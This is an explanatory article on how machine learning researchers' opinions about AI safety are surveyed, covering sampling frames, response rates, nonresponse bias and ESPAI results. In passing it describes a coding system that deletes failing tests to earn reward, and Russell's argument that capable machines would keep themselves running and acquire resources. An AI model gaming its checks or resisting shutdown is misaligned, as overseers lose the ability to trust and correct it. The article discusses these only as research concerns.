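# What machine learning researchers think about AI safety, and how their opinion is measured

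## What does it mean to ask what machine learning researchers think about AI safety?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their abilities from data, and it underlies nearly everything that people now call artificial intelligence (AI). For about ten years, people have tried to find out whether the researchers who develop it think it could do serious harm, and what those researchers think anyone should do about that. They have used questionnaires and interviews and, more indirectly, counted papers or read the signatures under open letters. The results usually reach the public as a single percentage. Its meaning depends on whom the surveyors asked and exactly what they asked, and neither is obvious from outside the field.

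### How the field publishes

Unlike researchers in most sciences, who publish in journals, machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three most important are annual: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers submit a complete paper by a fixed date, other researchers review it without knowing who wrote it, and the organisers accept or reject it. NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May for this year's papers and a date of 24 September for decisions. The meeting will run from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026).

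The main track is a conference's full peer-reviewed programme, and it is hard to get into. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) counts 21,575 valid submissions and 5,290 acceptances, or 24.52%. NeurIPS also has separate tracks for datasets and evaluations and for position papers, which argue for a view. Workshops are one-day meetings on a single topic, held as part of the conference, that review papers less strictly and are more open to unfinished work. Many authors also post their papers on arXiv, a free public repository without peer review, often months before a conference decides on them. Some papers appear only there. *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on reviewing at ICML, notes that frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, release much of their research as reports because peer review would take too long.

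This system is convenient for surveyors. The conferences publish their author lists, the papers usually include email addresses, and everyone listed has had work accepted by reviewers from the field, so surveyors don't have to decide for themselves who is an expert. In most studies, "the machine learning community" has therefore come to mean the people who publish at these venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) started the practice by surveying researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues conceded that this group might represent machine learning without representing AI as a whole, and compared its answers with a survey of AI and robotics experts by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The groups' median estimates of when machines would match humans were close, at 2057 for the conference researchers, 2061 for Walsh's AI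 experts and 2065 for his roboticists. The comparison covered only timing, and Grace and colleagues allowed that the groups might differ on other subjects, which could include safety.

Surveys use conference authors as a stand-in for machine learning researchers, and that group has also changed. *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025) counts 1,678 submissions to NeurIPS in 2014 and 17,491 in 2024. ICML 2026 had 26,600, according to *Rejoinder*, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) predicts more than 60,000 for ICLR 2027. The field was still fairly small in 2015. A conference author today may well be a student on a first paper, while an engineer at a frontier laboratory who writes only internal reports is not on the list of people to survey.

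### What "safety" covers

AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, a team checks whether a chatbot will help a user grow a dangerous virus, and then trains it to refuse. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Suppose programmers reward a coding system every time its software passes a set of tests, and the system learns to delete the tests that fail. The system earns the reward without doing what the programmers intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the danger with advanced AI as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The virus example is a problem of misuse instead, because the harm would come from the chatbot doing what the user wants.

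People disagree about how much else belongs under "safety". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave a panel of experts a list of 24 AI risks from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Only one of the list's seven domains has "safety" in its name, and misalignment is one of six risks in that domain, along with others such as opaque decision-making and lack of robustness. The other domains include discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, unemployment and the energy that data centres consume. A researcher who mentions "safety" may mean anything from one or two of these risks to all 24.

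The main series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), uses a broad definition of AI safety research. The research group AI Impacts has run it among conference authors since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, defines AI safety research as any AI-related research that aims primarily to minimise risks rather than improve capabilities. An audit of a hiring algorithm for racial bias would qualify. In 2023, half of the respondents received an additional example, about bias, and the answers did not change. Perhaps respondents were already reading the term broadly, or perhaps they paid little attention to the examples.

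Because of the word "primarily" in that definition, whether research counts as safety research depends on its purpose. An experiment on getting a model to follow instructions reliably can be safety research in one group and product development in another. A respondent can decide for herself which it is, but someone who counts papers has to guess from the text.

### Four questions that sound like one

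"Are AI researchers worried about safety?" can stand for any of these:

- How likely is it that AI will do serious harm?
- How important is the problem?
- Should more work go into it than does now?
- Would this researcher do that work?

A hypothetical researcher, Ana, works on reducing the memory needed to train image models. She thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI ends in something as bad as human extinction. She still considers the problem very important, because even a 5% chance of a loss that size is an enormous expected loss. She wants society to spend more on it because, as far as she can tell, few people work on it. But she doesn't intend to work on it herself, because her skill is in numerical methods, her students need publications in their own area, and she wouldn't know which experiment to run first.

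A newspaper could truthfully report that Ana doubts there will be a catastrophe or that she is alarmed by the possibility, and someone reading her list of publications would conclude that she had never thought about it. Her answers are consistent because they depend on different beliefs. How important she thinks the risk is depends on the stakes as well as the likelihood. Whether she wants more research also depends on whether she thinks it can help now. Her colleague puts the risk at 30% but wants no extra safety research, because he thinks nobody can usefully study machines that do not exist yet. Someone who wants the research done may still leave it to others who they think would do it better. A third researcher thinks the danger is remote but works on alignment because the mathematics is interesting and there is grant money.

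Surveys about AI safety sometimes combine distinct questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and they acknowledge that the answers cannot show whether a respondent found a scenario especially disastrous or especially likely. They also asked how much safety research should be prioritized relative to its present level, so a respondent who thinks the problem is modest could still answer "more" because they think the present effort is tiny. When they asked separately about the importance of a problem and the value of working on it now, most respondents thought that Russell's argument pointed at an important problem, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

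### What people say and what they do

A stated opinion is the answer a researcher gives in a survey or an interview. Asking is almost the only way to learn what probability a researcher gives an outcome, because few put one in their papers, and it is the only way to take the four questions one at a time. But respondents risk nothing by answering, and many may be forming the opinion as they type. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

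Opinions formed on the spot are probably also more sensitive to wording. When the wording or type of question changes people's answers without changing their minds, survey researchers call it a framing effect. A clear example comes from ESPAI's questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in how many years HLMI would reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be after a given number of years. These are logically the same question, but answers to the first version put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away.

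An observable signal is something researchers do that may reflect their opinion, such as writing a paper, attending a workshop or signing a letter. Machine learning is unusually easy to observe because the field has no paywalls or publication fees and does much of its reviewing on an open platform, as *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) describes. A safety paper takes months that researchers could have spent on something else, so it is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. A signature takes only a minute and is closer to a stated opinion. But even a paper doesn't show what motivated it, since a supervisor's interests or an employer's product can lead to the same paper as fear of catastrophe. The absence of a signal is even harder to interpret, because researchers may write no safety papers for reasons unrelated to their opinion of AI safety.

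Published papers have also passed through peer review, whose outcome depends partly on luck. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites the result as evidence that acceptance depends a good deal on which reviewers a paper gets. The rest depends on the taste of other authors, because conferences now ask for one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer (about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions came without one, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports). A count of accepted safety papers therefore reflects both what some researchers wanted to write and what others were willing to accept. The count is also out of date, because a paper presented at NeurIPS this December was finished by May. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) argues that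 the annual cycle already struggles to keep pace with the research.

### Other experts, and everyone else

Journalists apply the words "AI expert" to several groups besides machine learning researchers. The 272 people on Saeri and colleagues' panel are an example of a different population. MIT researchers led the study, which ran from September to November 2025 and came out in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously over several rounds and see the others' answers and reasons before each new round. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a policy institute, or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The panel therefore included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Some were invited or nominated by a colleague,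 and others put themselves forward through a public form.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if present practices continued. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%. If governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%, while the estimate for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy. That threshold is far below human extinction, so the 21.5% is not comparable to an extinction estimate from conference authors. Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than other experts do, and that each panellist rated only the risks in their own field, where concern may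 be highest. The survey is a useful source on the views of people who study AI risk professionally, but it cannot replace a survey of people who mostly study something else.

Forecasters are a separate group, whose opinions carry weight because they have a record of accurate predictions. They tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than subject experts do. Conference authors have no such record, and Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. ESPAI is therefore better evidence of what the community believes than of what will happen.

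In 2023, 55% of the researchers asked said that the public's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. But about 80% of the researchers thought misinformation was an important concern, as did about 80% of American voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll that year.

### How the question arose

In the earliest poll on record, from 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about topics including the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". The polls that followed mostly covered only people attending a particular event: participants at a Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, 21 people at a meeting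 on artificial general intelligence in 2009, and 35 at another conference in 2011.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got answers from 170 of the 549 people they invited. They reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But 115 of the 170 answers came from participants at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy of AI and one on artificial general intelligence. These two groups put the chance at 35% and 36%. The other two groups, members of the Greek AI association and people on a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, were closer to ordinary technical researchers and put it at 19% and 21%. With a larger share of answers from groups like these, the overall figure would have been nearer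 one in five.

Grace and colleagues selected researchers by publication record rather than by attendance at a particular event. In May and June 2016 they sent an invitation that did not mention the subject to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 replied. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

By then people were using expert opinion as evidence in arguments about AI. In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had run his own poll, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Grace and colleagues conclude from the 2022 and 2023 answers that concern about existential risk is widespread among AI researchers and not confined to a few prominent names. The two claims seem to conflict partly because they treat the experts as having answered different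 questions. Ana, for example, does not expect a catastrophe but thinks a 5% risk of one is far too high.

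## Who has been surveyed, and can the answers stand for the whole community?

A survey includes a researcher's opinion only if the surveyors have her address and she replies. The list of people they draw their invitations from is called the sampling frame. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) uses the author lists of leading conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey on AI governance that used the same kind of list and added people who had taken part in ESPAI in 2016.

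O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, surveyed a broader group for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They collected 43,325 papers submitted to arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 under AI, machine learning, computer vision or language. Those papers had 165,226 different authors, and the team wrote to 99,516 of them, picked at random. They also describe two smaller surveys. Bao and colleagues wrote to the corresponding authors of papers in Web of Science, a database of academic literature. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society, got answers from 475 people.

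AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest ESPAI round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), describes how that round worked.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Answers collected | Invited | Answered | Incentive | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors, 2015 | May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | – | English |
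| ESPAI 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2021 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | payment | English |
| ESPAI 2023 | authors at six venues, 2022 | 5–24 October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | $50 | English |
| ESPAI 2024 | authors at the same six venues, 2023 | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | payment | English |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2018, plus ESPAI 2016 participants | 16 September–13 October 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | $250 gift card for one in ten | English |
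| London survey | arXiv authors, 2020–2024 | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 started (4,260 analysed) | none | English only |
| Bao and colleagues | corresponding authors in Web of Science | published 2025 | about 29,000 | 2,352 | – | – |
| AAAI panel | AAAI members | published 2025 | – | 475 | – | – |

The numbers invited to ESPAI 2022 and to Bao and colleagues' survey are estimates based on the published response rates of 17% and 8%, respectively. The six venues are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI.

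These frames define different populations. ESPAI's list includes only people who published at one of a few selective venues in the previous year. The London list goes back four years and isn't limited to selective venues, so it also includes social scientists who study AI, and scientists and engineers who have applied it in their own fields. About a quarter of the London respondents said their job did not mostly involve AI, including 32 who said it did not involve AI at all. But widening a frame doesn't necessarily change the results. Grace and colleagues report that when ESPAI went from two venues to six in 2023, the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

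The totals also overstate how many people answered any one question. ESPAI gives each respondent a random selection of its questions, which lets it cover more topics without making the survey longer. In 2023, 1,329 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question on how much society should prioritise safety research. In 2022 it was 263 of 738, and in 2016 it was 167 of 352. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, according to Grace (2025), *FAQ*, a reply to the survey's critics by Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts. Some critics had taken the smaller numbers as a sign that people were skipping questions. Because the questions are assigned at random, the smaller numbers make the results less precise but don't bias them toward any opinion.

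A project's claims about its own size need checking too. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round and the London survey, which had closed five months earlier, were both larger.

### One survey, several response rates

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered, and it depends on what counts as answering. Of the 99,516 people in the London survey's sample, 7.6% started the questionnaire, 5.3% completed it and 4.3% were included in the analysis, which excluded anyone who had not clicked "yes" on the consent form. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% as the response rate, following a professional standard that counts partial answers.

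ESPAI's response rate has fallen in every round, from 22% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. These rates include people who answered only part of the survey. Counting only those who finished lowers the 2023 rate slightly, to 14%, but lowers the 2022 rate to about 12%, because only 73% of that year's respondents reached the end.

The response rate for the 2024 round is harder to calculate, because AI Impacts received 2,052 answers and then removed 472 from people it had invited by mistake. Dividing the remaining 1,580 by the 19,874 invitations gives 8%, which is too low because the invitations still include the mistaken ones that nobody answered. If mistakes were as common among people who didn't reply as among those who did, about 15,300 invitations went to the right people, and the response rate is 10%.

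Sources can also disagree about how many people were invited to a survey. Zhang and colleagues say they contacted 3,030 researchers and 524 responded, a response rate of 17%. Grace and colleagues put the number invited to the same survey at 2,652, which would make the rate 20%.

Differences in how response rates are calculated matter when people use them to rank surveys. Grace writes that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for ESPAI in 2023. But her 15% counts everyone who answered any question, while the 4% counts only the people whose answers the London team analysed. The comparable figures are 15% and 7.6% for people who began the survey, or 14% and 5.3% for people who finished it. By these measures, ESPAI's response rate was about 2 to 2.6 times the London survey's, while Grace's figures make it nearly four times as high.

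A response rate of 10% or 15% is ordinary for ESPAI by the standard of a 2003 analysis that Grace and colleagues cite. The median rate across the 199 online surveys in that analysis was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. An ordinary response rate is not evidence that ESPAI is unbiased, however, since the other surveys may have been biased too.

### How much could the silent majority change a result?

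Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Its possible size is easy to work out. Suppose that a share *p* of all the invited researchers want more safety research, and that these people are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. If the others answer at a rate *r*, then for each person invited the survey collects *kpr* answers in favour and (1 − *p*)*r* answers from the rest. The rate *r* cancels, and the share in favour that the surveyors observe, *s*, is

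*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

Solving this for the true share gives

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

According to Portfolio, 72% of ESPAI's respondents in 2024 wanted more safety research, in ESPAI's broad sense of the term, and 28% did not. If researchers who want more are twice as likely to answer the survey as those who don't, each respondent in the 28% stands for twice as many researchers as each respondent in the 72%. The true proportions are then 72 to 56, and the share who want more is 56%. If they are three times as likely to answer, the proportions are 72 to 84 and the share is 46%, so a large majority among respondents would be a minority among researchers. The majority disappears once they are more than about 2.6 times as likely to answer. If they are instead only half as likely to answer, the true share is 84%.

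The formula includes neither the response rate nor the number of respondents. A survey with a 60% response rate could be just as wrong as one with 10%, although a very high rate leaves less room for *k* to be large. Adding respondents reduces only the error due to chance, which in a random sample of 1,580 people would be about two percentage points either way on a figure of 72%. A *k* of 2 shifts that figure by 16 points, and the London survey's larger sample does not correct for it.

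Calculating the worst cases avoids the need to guess *k*. At a response rate of 10%, about 7 of every 100 invited researchers said that they wanted more safety research, 3 said that they did not, and 90 did not respond. The true share is therefore between 7%, if none of the 90 want more, and 97%, if all of them do. These bounds hold whatever the nonrespondents think, but they are too wide to be useful. If only 28% of respondents had wanted more safety research, the bounds would have been 3% and 93%, so a survey that found strong support would give almost the same bounds as one that found the opposite. The bounds are this wide because they allow for absurd cases. For the true share to be 7%, every researcher who wanted more safety research must have answered the survey, while only 3% of the others did, which is a *k* of about 33.

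Nobody thinks *k* is as high as 33, but telling whether it is closer to 1 or to 3 requires evidence about who responds and why.

### How ESPAI tried to limit the bias

AI Impacts tries to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they take part. It writes to each author individually so that enthusiasts don't pass a link around among their friends. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. A $50 payment gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer. Reminders also help. In 2022, the response rate rose from 8–9% before repeated reminders to about 17% after them.

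Even a neutral invitation can reveal something about the survey, because it names the organisers and links to earlier surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an informal test of whether this affects response. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no affiliation or logo and others with various ones, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic difference in response, but says it was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the invitation and concentrating on the versions that seemed to work.

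People might also open the survey, see what it is about and leave. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Of the people who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished. Grace calculates that the median estimate would still be 5% if the 5% who left were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the later question about extinction. This argument is good for 2023 but weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents did not finish.

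For the 2023 round, AI Impacts also looked up details about many nonrespondents and compared response rates across groups. Women answered at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Since women were only about a tenth of the people invited, their lower response rate hardly affects the totals. If women and men differed by 10 percentage points on a question, correcting for it would shift the overall result by about a third of a point. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or a similar disaster, so the results would have shown slightly more concern if these researchers had answered at the overall rate.

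The gap between men and women gives a rough idea of how large *k* could be. Men were about 1.6 times as likely as women to answer. If people who want more safety research were also 1.6 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share in 2024 would be 62% rather than 72%, a sizeable correction but still a majority. The trend over time is also mildly reassuring. Support for safety research rose by only four percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and it might have risen much more if only the keenest people had kept answering as the response rate fell from 17% to 10%. But the figures would be just as steady if the bias were constant, or if it grew while opinion moved the other way.

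### What comparing groups cannot show

Comparing groups can reveal a response bias only if the bias is related to group membership. Suppose that support for more safety research is the same among men and women, professors and students, Americans and Chinese, and that in every group supporters are twice as likely as others to answer the survey. Every group then has the same response rate, and the respondents have the same mix of groups as the people invited. The surveyors would find nothing wrong, but their 72% would still be 16 points too high. Weighting the answers by group would not help either, because supporters are over-represented within every group.

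To detect this kind of bias, surveyors need to know something about the opinions of people who did not answer, which public records of a researcher's gender, university or citations do not include. AI Impacts came closer in its 2023 survey by asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who could not remember thinking about the subject, or had only come across it in a few conversations, are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about it. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

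This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the 5%. But it does not determine *k*, because people who have not thought much about AI safety can still be vaguely worried, or vaguely contemptuous of such worries, and either attitude might affect whether they spend fifteen minutes on a survey. The check also concerns a median for 2023, so it is not direct evidence about the 72% who wanted more safety research in 2024.

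### The critics and Grace's reply

When Grace (2024) posted the results of the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader with the username lilly objected in the comments that only 15% of those invited had taken part. The reader argued that many AI researchers do not seem very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and their answers would have been different. The reader wondered whether it would be better to invite a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and pay them much more, say $100 each. This makes statistical sense, since a smaller sample with a high response rate is better than a large one that most people ignore. The surveyors replied that they had tried $100 the year before, and that it had lowered the response rate if anything.

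Lilly's argument works only if the unconcerned researchers guessed what the survey was about, which the neutral invitation made difficult. It also relies on an impression of what most researchers think, which is the very point in dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may have a different bias and over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both biases could exist together, because people who expect AI to become very powerful may worry about it more as a result.

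Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* brought the criticism to general readers, and O'Donovan and colleagues later added their own. They object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. These objections concern the questions more than who answered them, so they could be valid even if everyone invited had taken part.

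In her reply of October 2025, Grace concedes that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate. She thinks that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that a few people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 her team gave people who declined the survey a link where they could say why, and only 12 did, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the expected results of such research, for example more advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace guesses that such refusals might account for something like 10% of nonrespondents, though she doubts the share is that high, and she says the effect would be small.

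We can check this with the 2024 figures. A tenth of the people who did not answer is about 9% of everyone invited, nearly as many people as answered the survey. If none of that tenth want more safety research, and the other nonrespondents think like the respondents, the share who want more falls from 72% to 66%. "Small" is a fair description if the other 90% of nonrespondents do resemble those who replied.

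She also denies that the survey is biased to please its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She says that money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of what she raised went to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 reducing bias while feeling obliged to the funders to create it.

In the same reply, Grace calls the London survey worse in most relevant ways, although it had 53% more respondents than ESPAI in 2023. She criticises its response rate and also objects that its organisers do not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, chose the population themselves without making the choice transparent, and seem to have excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires.

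The complaint about transparency is now weak, because the paper that O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 names the arXiv categories, the dates and the number of authors, and explains the exclusions. Discarding answers is hardly a fault in itself, since ESPAI's team later discarded 23% of the answers to its own survey in 2024. Grace is largely right about nonresponse. The London team sent two reminders but paid nobody, and people who answer a long questionnaire for free are likely to have some interest in the subject. The team assumes "some self-selection bias", but it is unclear which opinions that favours. A survey on the responsibilities of AI researchers might attract people who care about fairness or corporate power more than people who fear extinction, and both groups more than those who just want to get on with their work.

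### People the invitations never reach

Some researchers never received an invitation, because they were not on the list or their listed address did not work. The ESPAI team writes to every author whose contact details it can find, which probably works better for a professor with a web page than for a student who has since left the university. The London list includes researchers with papers from 2020, many of whom will have changed jobs by the summer of 2024. An author whose invitation goes to an address that nobody reads any more counts as a non-respondent, so old addresses, rather than reluctance, may explain part of the difference in response rates between the London survey and ESPAI.

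Language also keeps some people out of these surveys. The London survey was available only in English, though O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the researchers in their sample had published in English. Someone who can write a paper in a second language, often with help from co-authors, may still not want to answer a long questionnaire in it. China supplied 8% of the London respondents who named a country, compared with 11% from the United Kingdom, a low share given how much AI research China produces. Zhang and colleagues received so few answers from researchers in China that they left that group out of one comparison. ESPAI's lower response from people with first degrees from Asian universities fits the same pattern. Researchers who publish only in Chinese are unlikely to be in any of these sampling frames.

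The most discussed gap is staff at frontier laboratories. Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team thinks these researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 round because their companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years. The London team chose arXiv partly because researchers in firms use it, yet 77% of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23% worked in industry or government, and most companies that employ AI researchers are not frontier laboratories.

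Their absence may matter, because there are signs that they think differently from other researchers on some subjects. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical than the laboratory staff that AI could bring about explosive growth. With so few interviews, this is only weak evidence. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents in industry and in academia both gave extinction or a similar outcome a median probability of at least 5%, though "industry" there covers far more than the frontier laboratories.

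The underrepresentation of laboratory staff may not matter much for a figure about the whole community. If they were 10% of the field but only 3% of respondents, and differed from other researchers by 20 percentage points on some question, the overall result would be off by 1.4 points. The gap matters more to anyone who wants to know what the people training the most capable models think, because a sample of conference authors could be accurate for the field as a whole and still provide very little information about them.

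## How important do researchers say alignment and safety research are?

AI Impacts asks ESPAI respondents two kinds of question about safety. In one set, they read an argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous and judge the problem it describes. In a separate question, they say how much society should prioritise AI safety research in general. Answers to both have moved in favour of safety since 2016, but most respondents still don't think it is better to work on the problem in the argument than on other problems in AI.

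### Russell's argument and the questions about it

The argument comes from a comment that Stuart Russell published in 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists debate. He is worried about machines that are very good at choosing actions to reach a goal, not about machines becoming conscious. It is hard to write down everything people value, so the goal will probably leave something out, and a machine that pursues only that goal may push whatever is missing to an extreme. For example, a hospital system whose only goal is to shorten the waiting list for surgery could succeed by refusing to put anyone on the list. Russell adds that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, since both help it succeed.

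Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it is compared with them. The 2016 round is the only one for which Grace and colleagues printed the whole distribution of answers, including those to the separate question about society's priorities:

| Question (2016) | Lowest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest answer |
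|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | not a real problem: 11% | not important: 19% | moderately important: 31% | important: 34% | among the most important in the field: 5% |
| Value of working on it now | much less than other problems: 22% | less: 41% | the same: 28% | more: 7% | much more: 1.4% |
| Difficulty | much easier than other problems: 7% | easier: 19% | as hard: 42% | harder: 23% | much harder: 10% |
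| Priority society should give safety research | much less than now: 5% | less: 6% | about the same: 41% | more: 35% | much more: 12% |

For 2023, Grace and colleagues give figures only for the top two answers on importance and difficulty, and show the rest as bars in a chart. Russell's problem was "very important" to 41% of respondents and "among the most important problems in the field" to another 13%, a total of 54%, up from 39% in 2016. On difficulty, 36% chose "harder" and 21% "much harder", a total of 57%, up from 33% in 2016. Respondents' views on the problem's difficulty have therefore changed more than their views on its importance.

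The fourth answer option on importance is "important" in the 2016 table and "very important" in the later papers. If the questionnaire changed, later respondents were choosing a more strongly worded answer, and the rise is larger than it looks. But the 2016 table probably just shortened the label, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

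The right name for the problem is less clear. Grace and colleagues call it "the alignment problem" in their January 2024 preprint, but in the October 2025 journal version they call it Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI. The later name is safer because the questions refer only to "this argument" and "this problem", and a researcher could care a great deal about making today's chatbots do what their users intend while finding Russell's argument about future machines unconvincing.

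Respondents may also accept only half of Russell's argument, but they have to give a single rating to both halves. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Grace and colleagues report that 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which is close to Russell's point about incomplete goals. The only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not was taking actions to attain power, which is close to his point about resources.

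### Did the top answers really jump by 2022?

According to a secondhand account of the 2022 results, the share of respondents giving the top answer rose sharply from 2016: from 5% to 20% for the problem's importance, from 8% to 27% for the value of working on it today, and from 9% to 26% for its difficulty. The 2016 table confirms the 5% and shows 10% instead of 9%, a trivial difference. But only 1.4% of respondents in 2016 thought the problem "much more valuable" to work on. The 8% also includes the 7% who answered "more valuable", so the account compares a single answer for importance and difficulty but the sum of two for value. Anyone who reads the 8% as the top answer will think that answer was about six times as common as it was.

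The 2022 figures are harder to check because Grace and colleagues published that year's answers to these questions only as bar charts. They do confirm that respondents in 2022 considered the problem more important, more urgent and more difficult than respondents in 2016 did.

If the secondhand figures for 2022 are correct, the top answers then became less common, falling from 20% in 2022 to 13% in 2023 for "among the most important problems in the field" and from 26% to 21% for "much harder". Some of that could be chance. The 2022 round was small, and if about as many people answered this question as answered the one on society's priorities (263), the 20% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Still, it would be a mistake to extrapolate from the trend between 2016 and 2022.

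### Should society prioritise safety research more?

More surveys have asked this question, so the trend is easier to follow.

| Answers collected | Want more | Answers to this question | Definition of safety research | Authors invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 47% or 49% | 167 | ESPAI | NIPS and ICML |
| September–October 2019 | 68% | at most 524 | Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML, plus 2016 participants |
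| June–August 2022 | 68% | 263 | ESPAI | NeurIPS and ICML |
| October 2023 | 70% | 1,329 | ESPAI, with an extra example for half | six venues |
| December 2024 | 72% | at most 1,580 | ESPAI | six venues |

The first row has two figures because the 2016 table adds up to 47%, while Grace and colleagues now give 49% for the same round. Rounding could explain at most one of the two points. With 167 respondents, the difference is about three people, so it is too small to matter. The 2024 figure comes from Portfolio.hu.

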